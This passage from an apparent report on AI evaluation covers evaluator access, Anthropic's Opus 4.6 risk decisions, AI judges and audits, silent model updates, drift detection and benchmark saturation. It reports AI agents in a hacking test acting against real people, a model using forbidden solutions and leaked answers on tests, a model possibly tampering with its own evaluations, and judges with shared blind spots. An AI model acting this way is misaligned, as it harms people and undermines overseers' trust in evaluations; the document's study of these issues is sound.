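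With that access, AISI can publish quickly. It released the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Earlier that year, the average evaluation lag in medical papers was about eighteen months. The comparison somewhat favors AISI, which did not have to recruit patients or wait for journal publication, but it shows that a well-equipped evaluator can report on a model while it is still at the frontier.

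But AISI can't count on that access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. AISI got its access back after 17 days, a quarter of the average time between OpenAI's main releases.

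AISI also said in September that Anthropic had given nobody outside the US access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October, British AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When asked how long this would last, he said that a country relying on "someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how permanent any outcome would be, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

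Safety concerns can also delay testing. AISI reported in August that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had used their internet access to act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests, tightened the controls on internet access and added live monitoring, and that it could resume most work around 1 October. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the pause. As models become more capable, evaluators need stronger containment before they can start testing, and the formula above doesn't account for this.

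AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) concludes that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially because risks now arise while a model is still in development.

### Models that only their developers can test

Developers can test a model months before anyone else knows it exists. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources told her that the companies had struggled to control these models in tests, and that some staff wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

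The sources are anonymous and give no measurement to support "far more powerful". But companies have shown that they have stronger internal models by revealing some of what those models can do. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 problem about prime numbers. He had found the proof with an unreleased version of Claude.

*Frontier Lag* measured how far research lags behind the best public model, so its estimates leave out the gap between that model and the best internal one. Outsiders can't calculate that gap, and if companies stop releasing their best models, it could grow without showing in published scores.

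Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training. On that view, internal models need at least as much testing as public ones. But outsiders currently see only what the developer chooses to show them.

Outside evaluators can get a good deal of access. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is an outside check of Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the full text of its risk report, including five passages withheld from the public, shared a draft of an internal critique, and answered more than two dozen questions. The answers gave METR reasons to revise its judgment that it could not have found in the public report: some led it to drop or soften an objection, while another revealed methodological problems in one of Anthropic's experiments and made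 METR slightly more suspicious of the rest.

### When the developer runs out of tests

Better access doesn't guarantee an answer. Before releasing Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. For a model with that ability, Anthropic's safety policy requires a detailed argument that any misaligned goals the model might have would not lead to serious harm.

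Anthropic had built tests to rule out the ability to do a researcher's whole job. A low score is enough to rule it out, because a model that can't do short research tasks can't do the whole job. But a high score doesn't show that a model has the ability, because the job also includes planning over weeks, setting priorities and coping with unclear instructions.

Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of these tests for them to be useful. One task was to speed up a piece of machine-learning code. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. The model achieved 190-fold with the standard harness and 427-fold with an experimental one, so the result depended heavily on how well Anthropic had set up the model. On another task, the model sped up the training of a small language model 34-fold, and the threshold was fourfold.

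A few results stayed below their thresholds. On 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, the model solved 21.24 on average, just below the threshold of 22.5. This is weak reassurance, because flaws that OpenAI found in the benchmark may have caused some of the failures.

The decision therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether, with three months of improvements to the tools around it, the model would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher. The summary of the results gives the answer as 0 out of 16, but according to the detailed account, 11 people at first said that this was unlikely, three said that it was likely and two said that the model could already do it.

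Anthropic then contacted the five who had said yes, because several had given other answers that seemed to contradict this one. All five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. Those explanations may well be true, but Anthropic describes no such follow-up with the 11 who had said no, some of whom could have misread the question in the other direction. Checking only the yes answers could lower the number of yeses but not raise it.

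One reason to ask staff is that they use the model on real work, which no fixed set of tasks reproduces. They could name specific weaknesses, such as difficulty managing a week-long task alone or revising a plan when new information came in. Anthropic also included people who were not heavy users, in case enthusiasts overrated the model.

METR was not persuaded that a small survey would reliably catch a dangerous new ability. It also noted a lack of testable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but its confidence rested partly on evidence that was available only after release, because the public had by then used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

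Anthropic called the case for ruling out the ability "more tenuous than for any previous model" and wrote the risk report as a precaution, even though it had decided that the policy didn't strictly require one. The automated tests for biological weapons no longer ruled anything out, so Anthropic turned to trials with people and to experts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, had one week for its part of that work. Apollo Research tested the model's alignment but reached no conclusion.

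### Having AI do the testing

The strongest counterargument is that evaluators can use AI too. As models improve, they can do more of the work of writing tests, running them and reading the results, so the capacity to test should grow along with the systems. Evaluators already rely on this in two main ways.

A model judge is an AI model that grades another model's answers. Evaluators write a scoring guide, give it to the judge with an answer, and ask for a score. They also have people grade a sample of the answers to see how often the judge is right. AISI uses two grading models to score laboratory instructions from 1 to 10, where a score below 5 means at least one essential step is missing. To check the scores, it had people carry out some of the instructions in a real laboratory.

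In an automated audit, one AI model, the auditor, questions another. A person describes a behaviour to look for, such as hiding a mistake. The auditor invents a situation in which the behaviour might occur and simulates the user, and often the files and tools as well. It adapts to the responses of the model under test, and the exchange may run for many turns. A judge then scores the transcript, and people read the worst cases. Anthropic used this method to examine thousands of transcripts for Opus 4.6, far more than its staff could have produced and read by hand.

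AI can find real problems this way. When Anthropic had Claude compare results across its autonomy tests, Claude found two parts of the code-speed test in which Opus 4.6 had used forbidden solutions. Anthropic's staff had found the same fault in the previous model only by reading transcripts themselves.

Few published figures from 2026 show how often such checks fail, and those that exist are partial. Anthropic twice corrected Opus 4.6's scores after an improved automated check found cheating that the first version had missed, such as the use of leaked answers. The new check found three more cases on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and three on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. It found another 11 on BrowseComp when several copies of the model worked together. No score fell by more than 0.3 percentage points. These counts leave out any cheating that both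 checks missed.

The DeepSeek model that sorted abstracts for *Frontier Lag* offers a proper error rate, though for a much easier job: it missed about a quarter of the abstracts that generalised to AI. Suppose that a judge of transcripts also misses 25% of harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 transcripts, 100 of them harmful, it would flag 75 harmful and 198 harmless ones, or 2.73% in total. That is nearly three times the true rate, but evaluators who know both error rates can correct for them:

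true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that is (0.0273 − 0.02) / (0.75 − 0.02), which gives the correct answer of 1%.

The correction fails if the judge's accuracy changes with the model it is judging. Suppose a new version does harm just as often but less obviously, so that the judge now misses half the cases. It flags 248 transcripts, and correcting this count with the old error rates gives 0.66%. Harmful behaviour appears to have fallen by a third when it hasn't changed. To avoid this, evaluators have to grade a fresh sample by hand for every new version, which is the slow work the judge was meant to replace.

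Adding a second judge helps only if the two make different mistakes. If two judges each miss 25% of cases independently, about 6% of cases will get past both. If they miss the same cases, the figure stays at 25%. Judges that come from the same developer or share much of their training data are likely to share some blind spots with each other and with the model they grade. Evaluators can measure this by planting known faults and counting how many no judge catches, but they can only plant faults that somebody has thought of.

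Short of time, Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for the model's own evaluations and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with dangerous goals could have tampered with the tests, but judged the risk small, partly because it had found no sign of such goals in Opus 4.6. That reason is somewhat circular, since some of the evidence came from evaluations that the model had helped to repair. An older model or one from another company could do the same repairs without this problem, though perhaps less well.

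AI can't remove every cost either. One AI company told Canal that he didn't need to buy secret software flaws because its model could search the open internet for new ones. This would save money, but it is risky, as the Hugging Face break-in and AISI's own incident showed.

Using AI for the rest of an evaluation doesn't speed up checks against the real world. According to AISI, a model can write laboratory instructions in seconds, while an expert needs several hours, and a model judge can then score them. Finding out whether the instructions work still takes as long as the experiment. The more AI speeds up the writing and scoring, the more likely these checks are to determine how long an evaluation takes.

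## Finding out that a model has changed or been withdrawn

People who rely on an old evaluation need to know whether the provider is still running the same system, and an unchanged name doesn't guarantee that it is.

### What can change behind a stable name

A provider can change at least six things without changing the name that customers use:

- the model's parameters, also called weights, which further training alters
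- numerical precision, because storing each parameter with fewer digits makes a model cheaper to run
- the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message
- safety filters, separate programs that screen requests and answers
- routing, the rules that decide which model or server handles a request
- the hardware, and the software that runs the model on it

Only new parameters or a different numerical precision change the model itself, so a provider can truthfully say a model is the same even though its answers have changed.

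*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects how a system behaves and that the provider doesn't publicly disclose. The paper examines the public documents of nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All nine offer versioned names and five explain how to request a fixed snapshot, but only two publish a full list of the snapshots their aliases currently point to. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat, for example, has pointed to several versions since May 2024. None of the nine publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one its safety report describes.

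The study measured disclosure, not how often silent updates happen. Sometimes the provider doesn't know about a change either. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone found them. At the peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A duty to disclose changes would not have helped during those weeks, because nobody had found the faults yet.

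### Why identical requests get different answers

An unchanged model can give different answers to the same question, so comparing two answers is not enough to show that a model has changed. Some of this variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software should always pick the most likely token.

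Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero. A server handles several requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the computer adds numbers. The order affects the result because the computer rounds after each step. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) identifies batch size as the source of such variation when a model runs on a single graphics processor. Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab, which considers varying server load the main reason that commercial services answer identical requests differently.

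If two tokens are almost equally likely, these tiny rounding differences can determine which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on that token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports tests of a small reasoning model on competition mathematics at temperature zero, using 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. At the common 16-bit precision, accuracy varied between the combinations with a standard deviation of up to 9%. At 32-bit precision, the variation almost vanished. A score can therefore change by several points even when the model's parameters stay the same.

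### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

By July 2023, many ChatGPT users suspected that GPT-4 had become worse since its release in March. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) seemed to confirm this. They compared OpenAI's March and June snapshots of GPT-4, and in one test they asked each whether 500 numbers were prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%.

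Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no". They ran the same models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version nearly always guessed "prime", and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In their view, neither version could do the task, and only the default guess had changed.

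Chen and colleagues added 500 composites to their test when they revised the paper. Their published counts give these success rates for GPT-4:

| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The March version's 70.4% on composites doesn't necessarily count against the critics, because a model could score almost as well without real skill. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A model that checked only the last digit and otherwise guessed "prime" would score about 67%. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30, so that shortcut wouldn't have worked in their test. The revised figures therefore fit their explanation fairly well, though they don't prove it.

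GPT-4's behavior had still changed between March and June. The prompt told the model to think step by step, but Chen and colleagues found that the June version mostly ignored this instruction, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. In March, the instruction had raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but in June it made no difference. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the June version was adding explanatory text around the code, and nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct. The June version did much better on questions that required combining several facts.

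Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished capability, what a model can do, from behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. A fall in a score shows that behaviour has changed. To show that a capability has gone, evaluators also have to try other prompts and remove incidental obstacles, such as extra text around the code in a model's answer. The distinction doesn't help a company whose software stops working because the answers arrive in a new format. Some changes may also reduce capability, for instance if a provider quietly switches to a smaller model at busy times.

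### Detecting a change with a statistical test

Chen and colleagues knew they had two versions because OpenAI had named both. Someone monitoring a service for silent updates doesn't know whether there are two versions, but can check with a two-sample test. The test starts from the null hypothesis that P, the distribution of the service's responses to a prompt on one date, equals Q, the distribution on a later date. The monitor rejects this hypothesis only if the samples from the two dates differ by more than the usual noise would explain.

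Benchmarks can serve as samples, but running them continuously is expensive. DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and introduces a far cheaper test. An API is the interface through which programs send requests to a model, and some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. These probabilities contain much more information than the answer alone, since a small change in the model can shift them without changing which token is most likely.

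The monitor sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, together with the logarithms of the probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates. It repeats this several times on each date. If a token is missing from one response's list, the monitor fills in the lowest value on that list. It then averages each token's log probabilities for each date and calculates

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

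where a₁ is the average for token 1 on the earlier date, b₁ is its average on the later date, and n is the number of tokens.

Here is an invented example with four requests in September, four in October and three tokens:

| Token | September | Average | October | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | −0.50, −0.52, −0.48, −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.60, −0.62, −0.59, −0.59 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
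| "It" | −1.20, −1.18, −1.22, −1.20 | −1.20 | −1.05, −1.03, −1.06, −1.06 | −1.05 | 0.15 |
| "X" | −2.50, −2.54, −2.46, −2.50 | −2.50 | −2.55, −2.51, −2.56, −2.58 | −2.55 | 0.05 |

The differences average 0.10, so S = 0.10. The probability of "The" has fallen from about 61% to 55%, but it is still the most likely token. Someone reading only the answers would probably notice nothing unusual.

The monitor uses a permutation test to find out whether 0.10 is more than noise. If nothing changed between the months, the labels "September" and "October" are arbitrary, and shuffling them should often give an S just as large. There are 70 ways to divide eight responses into two groups of four. Only two, the real division and the same division with the labels swapped, give an S of 0.10 or more. The p-value, the probability of an S at least this large if nothing has changed, is therefore 2/70, or about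 0.029. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the monitor reports a change.

### How well the test works

To find out how small a change the test can detect, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models. They trained some copies on 1 to 512 extra conversations, deleted parameters from others and added random noise to the rest. They compared their test with model equality testing, which compares the text of longer answers to 25 prompts, and with the benchmark method, which compares accuracy on 100 algebra questions.

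They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that comparing a model with an altered copy gives a larger test statistic than comparing the original with itself. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

| Method | AUROC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra benchmark | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

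The advantage in accuracy over the algebra benchmark is uncertain, because the confidence intervals overlap. The advantage in cost is enormous.

You can't tell from an AUROC how many false alarms a monitor will raise. An hourly test runs 8,760 times a year, so a significance threshold of 0.05 would give about 438 false alarms a year for a model that never changed. One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) used it in *You've Changed* when comparing many features of generated text at once, such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead describes a monitor that accumulates evidence over time with a statistic designed for repeated checking.

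Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints (each is one model served by one provider) for up to several months in 2025. They reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so the change in the invented example would not have counted. They found 37 suspected changes, but probably missed many smaller ones because their rule was so strict.

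Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, but those endpoints also had a higher rate of suspected changes. The seven companies that mainly host open-weight models had about one change per endpoint per year. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together had about one per endpoint every four years, although that figure is based on only three changes. OpenAI's own 19 endpoints had none.

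No provider confirmed any of the 37. Lambda and Nebius, two of the hosts, said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. In one case, the tokens had changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the host divides text into tokens. The test can't distinguish a case like that from a new model, or new hardware from a new system prompt. It can also miss important changes. For example, the response to the letter "x" may have stayed the same when OpenAI repaired GPT-6 Sol's handling of images in September 2026.

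Providers can also make the test impossible. Chauvin and colleagues used OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through it returned log probabilities. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token requests there.

### Detecting a change from the answers alone

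Chauvin and colleagues published a method in 2026 that needs no log probabilities. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely reply. At temperature zero, rounding noise decides between them, so the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change in the parameters can break the tie, after which the model gives the same reply every time.

To find such prompts, the monitor sends many random short inputs three times each and keeps those that produce more than one reply. It then sends five of these prompts 50 times each and uses the replies as a reference. In each later check, it sends each of the five prompts three times and compares the replies with the reference. If each prompt has two equally likely replies, an unchanged model will give three identical replies to any one prompt a quarter of the time, and to all five in about one check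 in a thousand.

The method reached an AUROC of 0.9 on altered copies of nine small models, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best earlier method that used only the answers scored 0.61 at the same cost.

The researchers then monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, confirms one of these. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. Customers who had not read the changelog would have received answers from a model they hadn't asked for.

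Frontier models are the hardest to monitor this way. Many of them reason before they answer, and if the provider hides the reasoning, the monitor can't see the model's first token. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one tied prompt on 78% of the 131 endpoints they tried, but they left out expensive endpoints, so that figure may not hold for the most capable models.

### Detecting a change in dispositions

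A one-token test can't show whether a model has become more willing to help with crimes or to resist being switched off. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls such stable tendencies a model's disposition. He built a test that measures changes in disposition, and he reports the smallest change it can detect.

The main test has 30 questions on self-interest, such as whether the model would accept more access or resources than its task needs. Each question has six wordings, and another AI model classifies the answers. Kaplan first compared two samples from each model, which differed by 0.6 percentage points on average. In a similar check in 2023, Chen and colleagues found that a version contradicted itself on 2.8% or 7.0% of questions, depending on the model.

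Kaplan then created changes of known strength. He trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. The table gives the change in the rate of acceptable answers on self-interest, in percentage points, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice:

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
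|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested with reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Tested with reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

The copy trained on 75% harmful answers looked no different from the one trained on correct advice when reasoning was on, but its rate of acceptable answers was 30 percentage points lower when reasoning was off. Readings of the model's internal state also rose steadily with the share of harmful answers in its training data, so the change was present even when the answers didn't show it. At the 75% level, about 256 tokens of reasoning (a few sentences) were enough to hide most of the change.

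One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so the training mainly altered how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning gives the original safety training a chance to take effect. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, an evaluator who retests a model only with reasoning on could miss a change that appears when a company turns reasoning off to save money.

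Kaplan also states how large a change could go undetected. With reasoning on, the self-interest test would usually detect a drop of about 3 points. With reasoning off, answers vary more, so the test could miss drops of 6 or 7 points. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

His evidence comes from two small models that he altered himself, not from a provider's real update, and he decided which answers counted as acceptable. However, he cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

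### Whether a change matters

None of these methods shows whether a published conclusion still holds; someone has to repeat the original evaluation to find out. The cheap tests can indicate when to do so, and Chauvin and colleagues recommend using theirs as an alarm that prompts a closer look.

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) describes trying to repeat an audit after a year. In the original audit, run in September 2025, four language models decided how much to invest in a start-up whose founders differed only in name and university. When he tried to repeat it, only one of the four models was still available to him under its old name. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage was about four-fifths of its original size.

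The replacements for the other models showed the same bias, in different sizes and forms. Facchini concludes that the bias is a lasting feature of language models as a class, but that any measurement of its size applies to only one model and goes out of date. His evidence that the bias persists is fairly strong, since every model favoured elite graduates in every round of the main audit. The claim that a model can drift under an unchanged name is based on a single model, and he can't say what its provider changed.

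New York City requires employers to have AI hiring tools audited for bias, and an audit counts as evidence for up to a year. The providers that Facchini studied promise between zero and six months' notice before they change or withdraw a model, and in the two cases he could check, they gave less notice than they had promised. An audit can therefore remain legally valid after the model it describes has been changed or withdrawn.

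### When the provider withdraws the model

Withdrawal is usually easier to notice than a silent update, because requests for the model fail. The main problem is that nobody can then repeat a study that used the model. Narayanan and Kapoor could test the prime-number claim in 2023 only because OpenAI still offered both versions of GPT-4. If OpenAI had withdrawn the March version, they could have criticised the choice of numbers, but they couldn't have tested that version on others.

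Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, counted how often this problem arises. They searched the abstracts of biomedical papers for named models and looked up the retirement dates of the 50 most common. They found 8,931 pairings of a paper with a model it used, from 5,242 papers. In 3,715 of these pairings (42%), the provider had retired the model by the time the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years. In 256 pairings, the model was already retired on the day of publication. For models with a known retirement date, the average time between publication and retirement was about 18 months.

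Claude Sonnet 3.5 was available for about 16 months, and a third of the 172 papers that used it appeared after Anthropic had withdrawn it. OpenAI is due to retire GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release, and at least 170 biomedical papers have used it.

The 42% figure is probably too low an estimate of how much work researchers can no longer repeat. GPT-4o accounts for about 1,300 of the pairings, and it counts as safe because OpenAI had not announced a date for withdrawing it from the API. The study also left out papers that said only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", which are even harder to repeat. But providers can postpone retirements, and many of these papers will never need an exact repeat.

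### Open-weight models as fixed specimens

Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using open-weight models for work that others must be able to repeat, and storing a copy of the parameters alongside the paper. A provider can't withdraw or revise a copy that researchers already hold. Researchers can also do things with it that a commercial service rarely allows, such as training altered versions or reading the model's internal state, both of which Kaplan's experiment required.

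A downloaded model stays the same only if the researchers run it themselves, as the changes at hosting companies show. They also need to record the numerical precision, hardware and software, since differences in these alone can change a score by several points.

The main objection is that open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The best open model's lag was 64 days when Kimi's parameters were released on 4 November, and it will keep growing by a day each day until a better open model appears.

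Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That gap is larger than the 3.5 points Gringras and Salahshoor found in papers with a stated test date, so many researchers would have to accept a weaker model than they use now. For a slow study, though, the added lag is modest. Starting three or four months behind the frontier would have added about a fifth to the Oxford medical trial's lag of 17.6 months.

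An open-weight model suits research on how a method works or why a failure occurs, because other researchers can check every step on the same model. It is a poor substitute for a closed model when the question is whether ChatGPT gives the public safe medical advice, or whether the most capable model can break into a company's network. Evaluators have to test the closed model to answer those questions, but they can run an open-weight model alongside it as a control. If the control's score also changes between two dates, at least part of the apparent change in the closed model probably comes from the harness or the hardware.

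## Comparing scores across model versions and revised tests

When monitoring detects that a system has changed, evaluators still need to find out whether it got better or worse, and by how much. If they have access to both versions, the simplest way is to give both the same questions under the same conditions. Even then, a small difference between their scores can be noise.

### Two versions on the same questions

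Suppose an old version answers 140 of 200 questions correctly (70%) and a new one answers 144 (72%). Matching the answers question by question gives this:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 126 | 14 |
| Old version wrong | 18 | 42 |

The versions did equally well on 168 questions, so only the other 32 can separate them. On those, the new version gained 18 and lost 14. With g gains, l losses and n questions,

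difference = (g − l) / n

standard error = √(g + l − (g − l)² / n) / n

The difference is 2 points, with a standard error of 2.8. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from −3.5 to +7.5 points, so the new version could be better, the same or slightly worse. In 32 tosses of a fair coin, a split of 18–14 or more uneven occurs about 60% of the time.

Matching the answers question by question reduces the standard error, which would be 4.5 points if each version had taken a different set of 200 questions. But a two-point gain wouldn't be convincing even if the new version gained four questions and lost none, because four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight. At the rates in the table, it would take about 1,500 questions to distinguish a two-point gain from chance.

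Some important tests have far fewer than 200 questions. FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, had 48. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, one in the ChatGPT app and one in Epoch's harness. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each run, but only four were the same. If the runs had come from two models, someone might have concluded that the models had different strengths.

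Large gaps can also be uncertain on a test this size. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had access to and 55% of the 20 that Epoch withheld. That 30-point difference wasn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.07 on an exact test). Running the model more times would reduce the error from variation between runs, but not the error from having so few problems.

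### When a test runs out of room

When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 out of 41 problems on the version then in use. A later model can improve on that by one problem at most. The test is saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. A saturated test can still show that a new version has got worse, but it can't measure further progress.

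OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam was 8% when Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 74.2% in November 2026. But Fable 5.2 could use tools and the models in the original paper could not, so the two scores don't measure quite the same thing.

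Hacking tests became too easy especially fast. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company's AI agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise. By the end of 2025, the company considered these benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". Most of them consisted of isolated puzzles or searches for flaws that had already been found and fixed. In June 2026, the testing company Irregular released a replacement that measures steps in a real attack, such as running code on a remote machine or reaching a restricted network.

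A perfect score can also come from an easy selection of tasks. *GPT-6 Astra*, by the technology company noze, reports that the model's score fell from 100% to 39% on a hacking test rebuilt without historical security flaws. Models may have read about the old flaws in training, or the new ones may be harder. Either way, the model still had plenty of room to improve at hacking when it scored 100% on the first test.

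### When the test changes too

The rise from 5% to 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 spans two versions of the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems across all four tiers. According to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch released the second version on 12 June. It had corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven.

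Digital Applied (2026) reports that every model's score rose on the new version of the test, while the ranking of the models stayed much the same. Epoch had probably marked correct answers as wrong because of the errors. It is therefore fairly safe to claim that one model beat another on the old version, but not to compare an old score with a new one.

GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the first version in March 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored about 88% on the second in June. This 50-point difference may overstate the gain, because about 19 of the 48 problems in the first version were faulty. If nobody could have got credit for the faulty ones, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of about 29 sound problems, or roughly 60%, and the real gain could be less than 30 points. The correction matters much less for the whole period since July 2025, because it raises the starting score only from 5% to about 8%.

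The reliable solution is to rescore the old model on the new test. If only the answer key was wrong, evaluators can regrade saved answers, as Epoch did for one Tier 4 problem in January 2026. If the question has changed, they have to run the old model again, which is impossible once the provider has withdrawn it.

Humanity's Last Exam has also changed. Its makers released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in tests by Artificial Analysis. Fable 5.2's 74.2% came from a different question set, so the gap between the two scores reflects differences in the questions as well as the models.

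### Linking tests through the models they share

No single test can cover several years of progress, because a test hard enough to separate today's models would have given every 2023 model a score near zero. But evaluators can link an old test to a new one if some models have taken both. The method comes from item-response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who took different exams.

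Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model an ability C and each test a difficulty D on the same scale. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where the slope α controls how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Turned around, the formula gives the distance between a model and a test:

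C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

Take three invented models and two tests, and assume that both tests have a slope of 0.1:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | not tested | 73% |

We set A at 100 as the scale's starting point. A scored 50% on the easy test, so that test's difficulty is also 100. B scored 88% on the easy test, which puts it 20 points above that test, at 120. B scored 27% on the hard test, which puts it 10 points below that test, so the hard test's difficulty is 130. C scored 73% on the hard test, which puts it 10 points above that test, at 140.

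C is therefore 40 points ahead of A, although they never took the same test. The formula also predicts that C would get about 98% on the easy test and A about 5% on the hard one. Anyone who can still run the models can check those predictions.

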